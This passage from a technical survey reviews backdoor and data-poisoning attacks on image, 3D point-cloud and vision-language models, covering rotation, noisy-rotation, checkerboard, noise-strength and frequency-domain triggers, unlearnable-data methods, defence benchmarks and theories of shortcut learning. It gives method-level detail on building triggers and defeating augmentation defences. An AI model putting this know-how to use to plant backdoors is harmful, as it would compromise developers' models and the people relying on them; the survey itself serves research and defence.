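| ZIP | 82.27 / 98.89 | 65.92 / 98.57 |
| Neural Cleanse | 72.28 / 5.88 | 62.92 / 0.65 |
| UNICORN | 74.99 / 0.87 | 68.56 / 41.86 |
| BTI-DBF | 89.89 / 4.80 | 72.00 / 6.94 |
| REFINE | 90.54 / 1.21 | 66.19 / 2.71 |

BDMAE hides parts of a picture and fills them in with a trained model, while ZIP rebuilds the picture with a diffusion model. Both are designed to erase added patterns, but a faithful reconstruction of a tilted object keeps the tilt, so the trigger unsurprisingly survived.

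Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BTI-DBF first estimate a trigger, then train a generator to remove it from incoming pictures. The result for Neural Cleanse is unexpected because it could not identify rotation backdoors in the earlier studies. Chen and colleagues warn that such methods often find a false trigger, which reflects a general weakness of the network, and that removing it can damage ordinary features. This could explain the 20-point loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the same damage may disturb the rotation by chance. Rotation is not the hardest trigger for every defence. BTI-DBF stopped BATT on both datasets with little or no loss of accuracy, but it was much less effective against a trigger blended faintly into the whole picture, which still succeeded 61.52% of the time on CIFAR-10.

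REFINE places a trainable image converter in front of the network and changes the meaning of the network's labels, without trying to find the trigger. For example, an output of "truck" might now mean "cat". The converter is then trained to alter cat pictures so that the network classifies them as trucks, using unlabelled clean pictures and the network's original outputs for them. Because the network no longer has to classify the altered pictures as cats, the converter can change them much more than an ordinary filter could.

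Most of REFINE's protection comes from changing the labels. In a separate test on BATT, the attack success rate was 72.46% without this step and 1.97% with it. The low rate does not prove that the network recognises rotated pictures correctly. If the trigger survives the converter and the network outputs the attacker's target label, REFINE turns that output into a different label, which may still be wrong.

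Yiming Li co-wrote both BATT and REFINE, so these results also do not come from researchers independent of the attack. Chen and colleagues describe BATT as a rotation attack, so the table probably does not cover translation triggers.

### Triggers that recent benchmarks leave out

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. They found that most tests used simple, visible patches and that BadNets and a blended pattern were the most common attacks. Their own experiments used five attacks, none of which rotates or shifts the whole picture. The closest is WaNet, which warps the picture slightly.

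*FLARE* (2024), a method for finding poisoned training pictures, was also not tested on rotation or translation triggers. Its 22 test attacks are variants of eight other triggers. FLARE looks for poisoned pictures that form a stable cluster in the network's features. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, rotated pictures did not always form such a cluster, but FLARE combines features from many layers and might do better.

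Testing without these triggers can make a different defence look best. In tests by Abad and colleagues, NAD was one of the two strongest defences on CIFAR-100 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. But on GTSRB, both of BATT's triggers still had a 99.99% success rate after NAD was applied.

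## Can transformations spoil learning, and can fixed noise act as a trigger?

An attacker can use either noise or rotation to ruin training or to plant a backdoor, depending on how the change is paired with the labels. The attacks described so far mostly use noise to ruin training and rotation to plant backdoors.

| Change | To prevent learning | To plant a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A different pattern for each class, on nearly all training examples | One pattern on a few training examples, and again at test time |
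| Transformation | A different blur, rotation or size for each class, on nearly all training examples | One rotation or shift on a few training examples, and again at test time |

CUDA prevents learning by blurring each class of pictures with its own filter. Rotating three-dimensional objects can also prevent learning.

### Turning each class of objects by a different angle

A point cloud describes an object as a list of points on its surface, each with three coordinates. Laser scanners on self-driving cars produce data in this form. A point cloud has no grid of pixels to blur, and moving its points one by one can make the surface visibly irregular. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable 3D Point Clouds*, instead moved all the points of an object together. If the columns of $X$ are the points of an object with label $y$, the altered object is

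$$X'=\lambda_yR_yX,$$

where $R_y$ is a rotation and $\lambda_y$ a scaling factor, both chosen at random for the class. The rotation tilts the object by up to 15° around two axes and turns it by up to 120° around the third. The scaling shrinks it to between 60% and 80% of its size. For ten classes, the program draws three angles for each axis, which gives 27 combinations, and assigns a different one to each class.

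They first tested each transformation separately on ModelNet10, a set of computer-made household objects in ten classes. The table gives the accuracy of PointNet, a standard point-cloud network, on unaltered test objects. PointNet scored 89.32% when trained on clean data.

| Transformation | Different for each object (%) | Same for all objects (%) | Different for each class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
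| Rotation | 91.52 | 87.89 | 29.85 |
| Scaling | 87.78 | 79.41 | 20.81 |
| Shear (slides points sideways in proportion to height) | 89.10 | 85.79 | 67.84 |
| Twist (turns points further the higher they are) | 92.62 | 92.18 | 63.22 |

As with noise, the damage comes from pairing the transformation with the label. After training on class-wise rotations, PointNet correctly classified 99.67% of test objects given their own class's rotation, but only 10.68% of those given another class's rotation.

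The next table shows average accuracy over 12 networks. ScanObjectNN contains scans of real indoor objects, and the version of KITTI used here contains road scans of vehicles and people.

| Dataset | Classes | Clean (%) | Rotation (%) | Rotation and scaling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet10 | 10 | 89.61 | 38.50 | 23.61 |
| ModelNet40 | 40 | 85.89 | 31.17 | 14.09 |
| ScanObjectNN | 15 | 66.91 | 55.87 | 25.35 |
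| KITTI | 2 | 98.84 | 55.71 | 47.26 |

Rotation alone barely affects networks that give the same output however an object is turned. One such network, RIConv++, scored 86.72% on ModelNet10 with class-wise rotation and 87.90% with clean data. Adding class-wise scaling reduced its accuracy to 16.53%.

A developer can counter both changes by randomly rotating and rescaling every object during training. On ModelNet40, this raised average accuracy across ten networks to 56.19%, compared with 84.86% with clean data. Random rotation alone gave 19.63% and random scaling alone gave 29.60%, because each left the other signal in place.

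Rescaling every object to a standard size may be a simpler way to remove the class-wise scaling. Many developers already do this, and Wang and colleagues rejected translation because ordinary preprocessing easily removes it. The study tested random scaling but not rescaling to a standard size. Without the class-wise scaling, the attack would depend on rotation, and RIConv++ can process objects regardless of their rotation.

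### Letting authorised users undo the change

An owner may want to keep strangers from training on the data while still sharing it with a partner. Multiplying by the inverse matrix restores the original object:

$$X=\frac{1}{\lambda_y}R_y^\top X'.$$

The owner sends the partner three angles and one scaling factor per class, which comes to 40 numbers for ten classes. The partner uses each object's label to choose the matching inverse transformation. In tests by Wang and colleagues, training on the restored data gave about the same accuracy as training on clean data.

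Being easy to reverse is also a weakness. As with CUDA's filters, anyone who has one altered example and its original can recover the matrix for the whole class. Here, matching three suitable points between the two is enough.

Wang and colleagues also adapted CUDA's simplified case of two round clouds of points. After class-wise rotation and scaling, the best boundary between the clouds becomes

$$\left(\lambda_{-1}^{-2}-\lambda_1^{-2}\right)x^\top x+b^\top x+c=0.$$

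The term $x^\top x$ is the squared distance from the origin, which helps because scaling makes one altered cloud wider than the other. As with CUDA, they proved that there is always a choice of matrices that makes this boundary less accurate on clean data than the original one.

### Why a small rotation works as a trigger in 3D

In photographs of traffic signs, a 15° rotation was a weak trigger because many ordinary signs already lean a little. Collections of 3D objects usually store every object in a standard orientation, so even a slight turn is unusual. Rotating a point cloud also changes only the points' coordinates and leaves no black corners that a network could use to detect the rotation.

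In *PointBA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) rotated 5% of the training objects by 10° around the vertical axis and gave them the target label. They tested four networks on three datasets, and the attack succeeded 93.1% to 100% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary objects fell by at most two percentage points. An angle of about 5° was enough for a high success rate, but the smallest angle they tried worked only 27.9% of the time.

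Randomly rotating the training objects around the vertical axis stopped the attack, but rotating them around other axes did not. Small random movements of the points and random scaling each lowered the success rate by less than five points. These results agree with those for photographs, where augmentation worked only if it covered the trigger angle.

Li and colleagues also used rotation to strengthen a different trigger, a small ball beside the object. All labels stay correct in this attack, so the network can learn the target class from the objects and ignore the ball. Rotating the poisoned objects makes them harder to recognise, which makes the ball more useful for identifying the class. On ModelNet10, the attack succeeded 23.8% of the time with the ball alone. The rate rose to 40.2% when they rotated each poisoned object at random, and to 53.8% when they used a trained network to choose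 the angles.

### What a noisy rotation adds

A mesh also describes a 3D object, but it joins the points into a surface of small flat faces. Ordinary rotation works poorly as a trigger for at least one mesh network, MeshCNN. In *Be Careful with Rotation*, Fan, He and colleagues (2022) tried ten random rotations on it, and the attack succeeded only 8.26% of the time on average. MeshCNN describes a shape by the angles and proportions around each edge, which stay the same when the object turns, so rotation gives it almost nothing to learn as a trigger.

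Their own attack, NRBdoor, uses a "noisy rotation". A true rotation matrix satisfies $RR^\top=I$, which means that it preserves every distance. NRBdoor instead starts from the identity matrix $I$, which leaves the object as it is, and adds small numbers to some entries. For example,

$$R_n=\begin{bmatrix}1&0.2&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

moves the point (0, 1, 0) to (0.2, 1, 0) and leaves (1, 0, 0) where it was. The two points were at a right angle as seen from the origin, but the angle is now about 79°. The change distorts the shape slightly, and a mesh network can detect this. Fan and colleagues argue that such errors look natural because sensors and matching software often produce imperfect rotation matrices.

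With 5% of the training data poisoned, NRBdoor succeeded 100% of the time on three mesh networks trained on a set of engraved cubes. Its success rate was 97.22% to 100% on a mesh version of ModelNet40 and 86.66% to 98.82% on a third dataset, which had only 16 training meshes per class and required much larger distortions. NRBdoor also works on point clouds, with success rates above 93%, although PointNet's ordinary accuracy fell from 89.20% to 84.15%.

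NRBdoor relies partly on a model. Fan and colleagues generate 20 random matrices, try some of them in short training runs of the victim's network, and keep the best. In one test, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with five trial runs and 85% of the time with one. A single run leaves nothing to compare, so an attacker who picked a matrix at random might often succeed without any model.

Random rotation and scaling during training lowered NRBdoor's success rate by only about five points, probably because a distorted object stays distorted when rotated. Fan and colleagues did not use translation because normalisation removes it, the same reason Wang and colleagues gave.

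### A checkerboard on twenty pictures

A fixed noise pattern can also act as a trigger in ordinary pictures. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made such a backdoor without changing any labels. The attacker adds one faint pattern to a few pictures that already belong to the target class, then adds the same pattern to any other picture at test time.

They derived the pattern by asking which one stands out most from the natural variation between pictures. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of clean pictures, which records how their pixel values vary together, and let the attacker add a pattern $\delta$ with strength $\alpha$. A linear detector with weights $w$ separates clean from altered pictures best when the shift in its output is large compared with the usual variation:

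$$\max_w\frac{(\alpha w^\top\delta)^2}{2w^\top\Sigma w}=\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

The result is largest when $\delta$ points in a direction in which natural pictures vary little. The attacker has no data from which to calculate $\Sigma$, so Yang and colleagues replace it with an assumption that neighbouring pixels are usually similar. They also use the same pattern $g$ for red, green and blue. The quantity to maximise becomes

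$$\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}(g_i-g_j)^2+\beta\sum_i g_i^2,\qquad -1\le g_i\le1,$$

where the first sum covers all pairs of pixels that are next to each other horizontally or vertically, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants.

Each pair contributes most when one pixel is +1 and the other −1. In a row of four pixels, the values 1, 1, −1, −1 make the first sum 4, while 1, −1, 1, −1 make it 12. On a full grid, a checkerboard gives every neighbouring pair opposite signs. Only the checkerboard and its reverse reach the maximum, whatever the values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$.

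In the table, the first success rate is for a test pattern as strong as the one in training, and the second is for a pattern 1.5 times as strong. The network is ResNet-18. CelebA-8 contains photographs of faces in eight classes.

| Dataset | Pictures poisoned | Share of all data | Share of target class | Strength | Success, same strength (%) | Success, 1.5 times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
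| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 10/255 | 95.72 | 99.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.1% | 10% | 10/255 | 96.39 | 99.48 |
| CelebA-8 | 20 | 0.012% | 0.04% | 10/255 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 520 | 0.4% | 40% | 16/255 | 83.76 | 98.14 |

Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed within half a percentage point of clean training. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 74.41% of the time with just one poisoned picture. The ImageNet attack had a poisoning rate of only 0.4%, but the attacker had to alter 40% of the target class. Vision transformers were harder to attack. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, the attack succeeded 35.77% of the time on ViT-Small.

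### How much the derivation explains

Yang and colleagues compared the checkerboard with other patterns, using 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures and the same strength each time.

| Pattern | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.64 |
| Computed from CIFAR-10's real covariance, colours free to differ | 10.23 |
| Computed from the real covariance, same for all colours | 93.48 |
| Horizontal stripes | 58.44 |
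| Vertical stripes | 84.01 |
| Checkerboard of 2 by 2 blocks | 33.93 |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 95.72 |

Random noise almost never worked as a trigger, although one random pattern per class is enough to ruin training when every picture carries it. When only 20 of the 5,000 pictures in a class are altered, the network still has to learn the objects, and learning the pattern as well helps it little. A trigger for this attack must therefore be much easier to learn than random noise.

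The derivation does not fully explain which patterns are easy to learn. When Yang and colleagues applied the original formula to real CIFAR-10 data, the pattern they found succeeded only 10.23% of the time. Most of the improvement came from requiring the same pattern in all three colour channels, which is based on a separate argument about how networks process brightness. The theory also gives horizontal and vertical stripes the same score on a square image, but their success rates differ by 26 percentage points.

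Blurring weakens a checkerboard because the pattern alternates at every pixel. A strong blur cut the success rate to almost zero on CIFAR-10 and to between 9.68% and 12.53% on ImageNet. The attacker can instead use coarser 2 by 2 blocks, which raised the success rate under strong blur to between 51.31% and 70.84% with 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures. BTI-DBF, which had stopped the rotation trigger in BATT, failed to reconstruct the checkerboard.

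### Noise whose strength selects the label

In *NoiseAttack* (2024), Miah, Icer and colleagues use the amount of noise as the trigger instead of a particular pattern. They add white Gaussian noise, in which each pixel's value comes independently from a bell curve. On CIFAR-10, they label aeroplanes with noise of standard deviation 5 as "bird" and those with standard deviation 10 as "cat". Noisy pictures from the other classes keep their correct labels, so the network learns to react to the noise only in pictures of aeroplanes.

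The noise has no fixed shape to recognise, but its strength is easy to measure. If noise with a standard deviation of 5 is drawn independently for 1,024 pixels, the measured standard deviation would typically be within about 0.1 of 5. In a real picture, the object's own texture makes the estimate less precise, but 5 and 10 are still far apart.

On a ResNet-50, the attack succeeded 93.19% of the time on average with two target labels. The rate fell to 77.20% with four, probably because the noise levels were closer together. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Miah and colleagues report results at the test noise levels that worked best, which often differed from those used in training.

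NoiseAttack also needs far more poisoned data than the checkerboard. With a VGG-16 network and two targets, it succeeded 46.49% of the time at a poisoning ratio of 1% and 91.28% at 10%. The comparison is uneven because NoiseAttack changes labels and the network has to learn two separate rules.

### Triggers for models that write about pictures

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written instruction and produces text, such as a caption or an answer. Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *FreqDoor*, planted backdoors in three such models with a trigger that covers the whole picture. A Fourier transform describes a picture as a mixture of waves, each with a strength (amplitude) and a position (phase). FreqDoor blends some of the amplitudes with those of a fixed second picture and keeps the original phases:

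$$\tilde A=(1-M)\odot A_c+M\odot\big[(1-\alpha)A_c+\alpha A_s\big].$$

Here $A_c$ and $A_s$ are the amplitudes of the clean and second pictures, $M$ is 1 for the chosen waves and 0 elsewhere, $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Objects stay in place because the phases carry most of the information about position. When the trigger is present, the model inserts the attacker's text into an otherwise normal answer. The table shows how often this happened, in percent.

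| Task and dataset | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, Flickr8k | 99.6 | 99.8 | 98.4 |
| Captions, COCO | 89.3 | 83.6 | 54.5 |
| Questions, VQAv2 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 79.6 |
| Questions, OK-VQA | 98.1 | 85.9 | 89.6 |

The attacker needs no model to make the trigger, but planting it takes much more control than the other attacks here require. The attacker trains the part of the model that connects pictures to language and poisons 40% of the training examples. The results are therefore weak evidence of what someone could do by only slipping a few pictures into a developer's data. Ordinary image processing also weakens the trigger. On Flickr8k, JPEG compression lowered its success rate on BLIP-2 to 64.0%, and blurring lowered it on LLaVA to 8.5%.

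Prodhan and colleagues review earlier attacks on vision-language models. The triggers they mention include patches, physical objects and text, but not rotation or translation. Their review is brief, so someone may have tested such a trigger, but for now there is no evidence on whether rotating or shifting an image can activate a backdoor in these models.

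## Why does a network learn the noise instead of the picture?

The animal or vehicle fills much of a CIFAR-10 picture, while the noise usually changes each pixel value by no more than 3% of its range. A network trained on the poisoned pictures still bases most of its answers on the noise. Researchers have offered several explanations, and each fits some experiments better than others.

### Linear shortcuts

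Yu and colleagues trained linear models, which only take weighted sums of the pixel values, on the noise alone. The models correctly labelled 91.5% of one version of error-maximising noise and 100% of the noise from four other attacks. A linear model trained on clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly labelled only 49.9% of its own training data.

Yu and colleagues concluded that the noise is a shortcut. In the standard example of a shortcut, a network learns to recognise cows by the grass around them and fails when the grass is missing. Unlike the grass, the noise is invisible and mixed into the object itself, so it was not obvious that a network would use it the same way.

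They also ruled out ReLU units as the cause. The networks that attackers use to compute noise usually contain these units, which pass on positive signals and turn negative ones into zero. ReLU units make a network out of linear pieces, which might have made its noise linear too. But when they replaced the ReLU units with tanh units, which follow a smooth curve, linear models could still easily sort the noise.

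Their patch noise is stronger evidence because they chose the property in advance, generated noise with that property without using a model, and found that the noise ruined training.

Zhu, Yu and Gao extended the argument from the noise to the poisoned pictures. Their theorem on random class-wise noise puts a lower limit on the chance that a linear model can sort every poisoned picture. It also covers patterns made of larger regions, with the number of regions $k$ replacing the number of pixel values $d$ in the formula. With 16 regions on CIFAR-10, the theorem again guarantees nothing, but a linear model still sorted 99.87% of the pictures. Its accuracy rose with the strength of the noise, from 46.53% on clean pictures to 67.85% at 1/255 and 89.06% at 2/255.

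### Why computed noise is often separable

Error-minimising and error-maximising noise have opposite aims, so it is surprising that linear models can sort both. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, found a reason in the way attackers compute error-maximising noise. They studied a two-layer network with random parameters, $f(x)=a^\top\sigma(Wx)$, where $W$ and $a$ are the weights of the two layers and $\sigma$ is ReLU. The labels $y$ are +1 and −1. A single step that increases the loss gives the noise

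$$r_x=-c_x\,y\,W^\top D_x a,\qquad c_x>0,$$

where $D_x$ keeps the hidden units that are active for picture $x$ and deletes the rest.

About half of the units are active for any picture, so $W^\top D_x a$ is roughly half of $W^\top a$ plus a random remainder. All the noise therefore has a component along the same line, and its direction along that line depends on the label, so a linear model only has to check the direction to predict the label. Zhang and colleagues proved that this works for every picture in the dataset with high probability if the pictures and the hidden layer are large enough. The proof also covers networks whose parameters stay close to their random starting values.

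Under other conditions, such as a high learning rate or a different method of computing the noise, linear models sorted the noise less accurately but still far better than they sorted pictures. Separability may therefore be partly a by-product of using gradients, so finding it in several optimised attacks does not show that it makes them work.

### Where linear separability fails

An attack can work even when its noise is not linearly separable. In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues showed this with autoregressive noise, which requires no gradients. A linear model correctly labelled only 39.58% of the noise patterns, compared with 53.88% of clean pictures, yet the noise still ruins training.

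Zhu, Miao and colleagues later compared nine attacks. For five of them, the table gives a linear model's accuracy on the training data and ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test pictures. Robust error-minimising noise is error-minimising noise computed against an adversarially trained network.

| Training data | Linear model, noise alone (%) | Linear model, poisoned pictures (%) | ResNet-18 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
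| Clean | – | 47.99 | 94.45 |
| Error-minimising | 99.32 | 99.37 | 24.17 |
| NTGA | 99.94 | 95.02 | 23.11 |
| Robust error-minimising | 92.97 | 81.46 | 22.94 |
| Autoregressive | 42.09 | 48.13 | 17.41 |
| Error-maximising | 86.53 | 56.96 | 11.21 |

The two kinds of noise that were hardest for linear models to separate reduced accuracy the most in this table. Across all nine attacks, the rank correlation between separability and lost accuracy was 0.03 for the noise alone and 0.28 for the poisoned pictures, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the attacks in the same order.

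Zhu, Yu and Gao call linear separability sufficient but not necessary. Yu and colleagues' patch noise supports the claim that it is sufficient, but separable noise can also be harmless. One random pattern per class did almost no harm to ResNet-18 once the pattern's length was reduced to 0.5, even though a linear model can easily tell apart ten random patterns of 3,072 values, however faint they are. Noise also has to be strong enough to stand out from the pictures and survive the crops and flips used in training.

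Those crops and flips are also a problem for the explanation. Zhu, Yu and Gao found that cropping and flipping easily break the linear separability of a poisoned dataset, although a two-layer network can still fit it. So the data a network ordinarily trains on is often not linearly separable, even if the stored dataset is.

Even when noise is separable, the network may not be responding to it. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* describes a test in which each training picture receives the noise from another, randomly chosen picture. The network gave the label that belonged to the noise 99.52% of the time for autoregressive noise and 94.10% for patch noise, but only 17.71% for robust error-minimising noise. A linear model can sort most of the robust error-minimising noise, but the network usually did not respond to it on a different picture, so its effect may depend on the picture it was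 made for.

Another objection is that the noise harms linear models less than ResNet-18, although a linear shortcut should fool a linear model most easily. Zhu, Miao and colleagues trained linear models on four kinds of poisoned data. These models scored 32% to 37% on clean test pictures, while ResNet-18 scored 10% to 24%. The linear models had less accuracy to lose, since they reached only 39.13% after clean training, but a model that relied on the noise alone should have fallen to about 10%.

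One possible reason is that a linear model cannot let the noise change how it treats the picture. Its score for a poisoned picture is

$$w^\top(x+\delta)=w^\top x+w^\top\delta.$$

On a clean picture the second term disappears, but the first still contains anything the model has learned about objects. A deep network can combine the two signals in its early layers and lose the features that respond to objects. This would explain the difference, but the experiments did not test it directly.

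### What counts as a simple pattern?

A broader explanation is that networks learn whichever useful pattern is easiest for them, whether or not that pattern is linear. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. It fits the evidence that the sooner a network learned the noise, the lower its peak accuracy on clean pictures tended to be.

That evidence has two weaknesses. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured speed and accuracy in the same training runs, so they could tell how simple a pattern was only by trying the attack. Speed is also a poor guide to final accuracy, because coarse squares and noise on individual pixels ended at nearly the same accuracy. Human judgement can't replace measurement, because smooth, slowly varying patterns may look simple but worked less well overall than the coloured squares.

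A pattern that is easy for one network to learn can be hard for another. Zhu, Miao and colleagues trained several types of network on the same poisoned data. The table gives each network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test pictures. LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network from the 1990s.

| Network | Clean (%) | Autoregressive (%) | Error-maximising (%) | Error-minimising (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
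| Two layers, fully connected | 56.15 | 56.75 | 55.78 | 32.50 |
| Three layers, fully connected | 62.12 | 62.02 | 61.03 | 28.54 |
| LeNet-5 | 80.68 | 73.33 | 31.38 | 26.30 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.45 | 17.41 | 11.21 | 24.17 |

Autoregressive noise reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 17.41% but had no effect on the fully connected networks. Those networks have no filters that slide across the picture, so they can't easily detect a rule that holds at every position. Any definition of "simple" therefore has to specify the network being trained.

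The number of examples matters too. When Zhu, Miao and colleagues added autoregressive noise to one CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 pictures, ResNet-18 recognised only 0.7% of clean pictures from that class. When they added it to a CIFAR-100 class of 500 pictures, ResNet-18 recognised 90%, compared with 88% after clean training. Error-minimising noise on the same class reduced this to 8%. The autoregressive rule may take more examples to learn.

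Strong augmentation can test the explanation by making the noise harder to learn. The augmentations that Zhu, Yu and Gao used as a countermeasure lowered a two-layer network's training accuracy from 99.98% to 35.20% on Regions-16 pictures and from 99.77% to 27.28% on pictures with error-minimising noise. In both cases, they also raised the deep network's accuracy on clean pictures above 75%. This change allowed the deep network to learn the objects, as simplicity bias predicts.

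### Measuring simplicity in advance

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a definition that does not depend on the outcome. They treat learning as compression. To send someone the labels of $N$ pictures in as few bits as possible, a sender can first describe a rule for predicting them and then correct its errors. Apart from a constant, the expected cost of a rule $p$ is

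$$L(p)+N\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*_x\,\|\,p_x)\right].$$

Here $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. The second term counts the extra bits needed because the rule's predictions $p_x$ differ from the true label probabilities $p^*_x$. When there is little data, a simple but unreliable rule has the lower total because its errors have added few bits. As the amount of data grows, those errors add up, and eventually a complex but accurate rule has the lower total despite its longer description.

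To estimate $L(p)$, they train a network on more and more examples and add up how much worse it predicts each new label than the fully trained network does:

$$L(p)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\ell_i-\ell_i^{\text{full}}\big).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on label $i$ for a network trained only on the earlier examples, and $\ell_i^{\text{full}}$ is the fully trained network's loss on the same label.

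Here, a rule is simple if the network needs few examples to learn it. Researchers measure each feature separately by shuffling the others so that only that feature predicts the label.

Researchers tested the theory on handwritten digits that also had colours and small watermarks linked to the label. For each setting, they calculated how much data a network should need to switch from one feature to another. The predicted and observed amounts had a correlation of 0.976.

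The same formula may explain why more data does not help when every picture is poisoned. If the noise identifies every label, a rule based on it makes no errors, so the second term stays at zero however large $N$ becomes. If 20% of CIFAR-10 is clean, however, that rule gives no information about the labels of 10,000 pictures. With ten classes, each of those labels adds $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits, or about 33,000 bits for all of them. Learning to recognise objects then lowers the total if it takes fewer bits than that, which is consistent with the high accuracy of networks trained on partly poisoned data.

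An attacker could therefore measure the noise's simplicity before testing it on clean pictures, by adding it to pictures whose objects are unrelated to the labels and counting how many examples a network needs to learn the noise. This would still require training networks, and the result would apply only to that type of network. Marty and colleagues also studied visible features, and in their theory a network switches abruptly from one feature to another, whereas their real networks switched gradually.

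### When the noise takes over

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* also shows when networks stop learning from the pictures. At each stage of training, it compares the direction in which clean pictures would change the parameters with the direction for the same pictures plus noise. The table gives the cosine similarity between the two directions for ResNet-18, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

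| Epoch | Error-minimising | Patch noise | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.649 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| 1 | −0.117 | 0.205 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.000 | −0.090 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.125 | −0.014 | 0.971 |
| 6 | −0.044 | −0.066 | 0.471 |
| 10 | −0.001 | −0.093 | −0.039 |

With autoregressive noise, the network trained for about four epochs almost as if the pictures were clean. With patch noise and error-minimising noise, the directions had separated by the end of the first epoch. This agrees with the earlier tests in which researchers retrained only the last layer and found that autoregressive noise left the network with more useful features than the other two kinds did.

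Perpendicular directions also help explain why clean pictures in a mixed collection remain useful. If a share $\alpha$ of the data is poisoned and the learning rate is $\eta$, one small training step changes the loss on the clean pictures by

$$\Delta L_c=-\eta\,(1-\alpha)\,\|\nabla L_c\|^2.$$

The poisoned pictures drop out of the formula, so the network learns from the clean ones as usual but in smaller steps. The formula is exact only when the directions are perpendicular. The table shows that this takes time. The measurements come from networks trained only on poisoned data.

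### Does the noise make a deep network linear?

The main claim of *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* is that poisoned data pushes a deep network towards behaving like a linear model, which cannot recognise complex objects. The paper designs its own noise, PIL, to cause this linear behaviour directly.

1. Train a linear classifier $f_{\text{lin}}$ on clean pictures.
2. For each picture, spend 30 steps adjusting the noise $\delta$ within a budget of 8/255 to minimise

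$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\text{lin}}(\delta),y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_{\text{lin}}(x-\delta)\,\|\,\text{uniform}\big).$$

3. Subtract the noise from the picture.

The first term makes the linear classifier predict the label from the noise alone. The second makes it rate every class as equally likely for the altered picture. For example, if the classifier gives a cat picture a score of 3 for "cat" and 1 for every other class, and gives the noise 2 for "cat" and 0 for the rest, then subtracting the noise leaves a score of 1 for every class. This removes the linear clues in the picture, and a new network can learn to associate the subtracted noise with "cat".

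PIL lets an attacker make damaging noise without using a deep network. The noise reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.00% to 2.26% on 100 classes of ImageNet. Making the CIFAR-10 noise took about 41 seconds, compared with 1,650 seconds for error-minimising noise.

The evidence that the trained network becomes more linear is less direct. The study uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an evasion attack that moves every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. If a score is a weighted sum with weights $w$, this step changes it by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, the largest change possible when no pixel value moves by more than $\epsilon$. On a curved function, a single straight step may do less damage. The study therefore treats a large loss of accuracy under FGSM as a sign of linearity.

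An FGSM attack of 1/255 lowered accuracy by 44.4 points when PIL had poisoned half of the training pictures, and by 28.0 points when the network was trained only on the clean half. Seven other poisoning methods, including patch noise and autoregressive noise, also made networks more vulnerable, adding 9.6 to 25.4 points to the drop in accuracy.

But FGSM also does more damage to a network whose output changes steeply, whether or not the network is linear. The study's measurements support this explanation, since PIL generally made the network's outputs more sensitive to small changes in the picture. A better test would compare the network's response with a straight-line prediction over a range of distances.

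The half-poisoned network also still scored 89.73% on clean pictures, so whatever the FGSM test detected had not stopped it from recognising objects. More linear behaviour may accompany the shortcut without causing a fully poisoned network to fail.

### Mutual information

Zhu, Miao and colleagues look at what happens to the network's features. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. For two quantities $Z$ and $Z'$ with discrete values, it is

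$$I(Z,Z')=\sum_{z,z'}p(z,z')\log\frac{p(z,z')}{p(z)\,p(z')}.$$

The mutual information between two fair coins is $\log 2$, or one bit, if they always land the same way, and zero if they land independently. In this setting, $Z$ is the network's features for a clean picture and $Z'$ is its features for the poisoned version. These features are continuous, so the formula uses an integral instead of a sum. Zhu, Miao and colleagues argue that an attack works by reducing the mutual information between $Z$ and $Z'$.

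| Training noise | Drop in estimated information | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0375 | 0.34 |
| Error-minimising | 0.0722 | 70.28 |
| Error-maximising | 0.1251 | 83.24 |
| Autoregressive | 0.1500 | 77.04 |
| MI-UE | 0.2153 | 84.50 |

The MI-UE attack uses a network to compute noise that makes the features of pictures in the same class more alike. Reducing the spread within each class provably lowers an upper limit on the mutual information.

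Across ten kinds of noise, the rank correlation between lost information and lost accuracy was 0.78. The ten include ordinary random noise, which does almost no harm, and MI-UE, which was designed to reduce the information. The correlation is 0.70 without the random noise and 0.57 when MI-UE is removed too. With only eight attacks left, 0.57 could easily be due to chance. It is still higher than the correlations for linear separability, and the measure also works for autoregressive noise.

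### What the information bound can prove

Zhu, Miao and colleagues support the idea with a theorem. If $R_{\text{clean}}$ is the network's expected error on clean pictures and $R_{\text{poison}}$ its error on poisoned ones, then under certain assumptions

$$R_{\text{clean}}\le R_{\text{poison}}-4I(Z,Z')+4H(Y)+\tfrac12 d(Z,Z').$$

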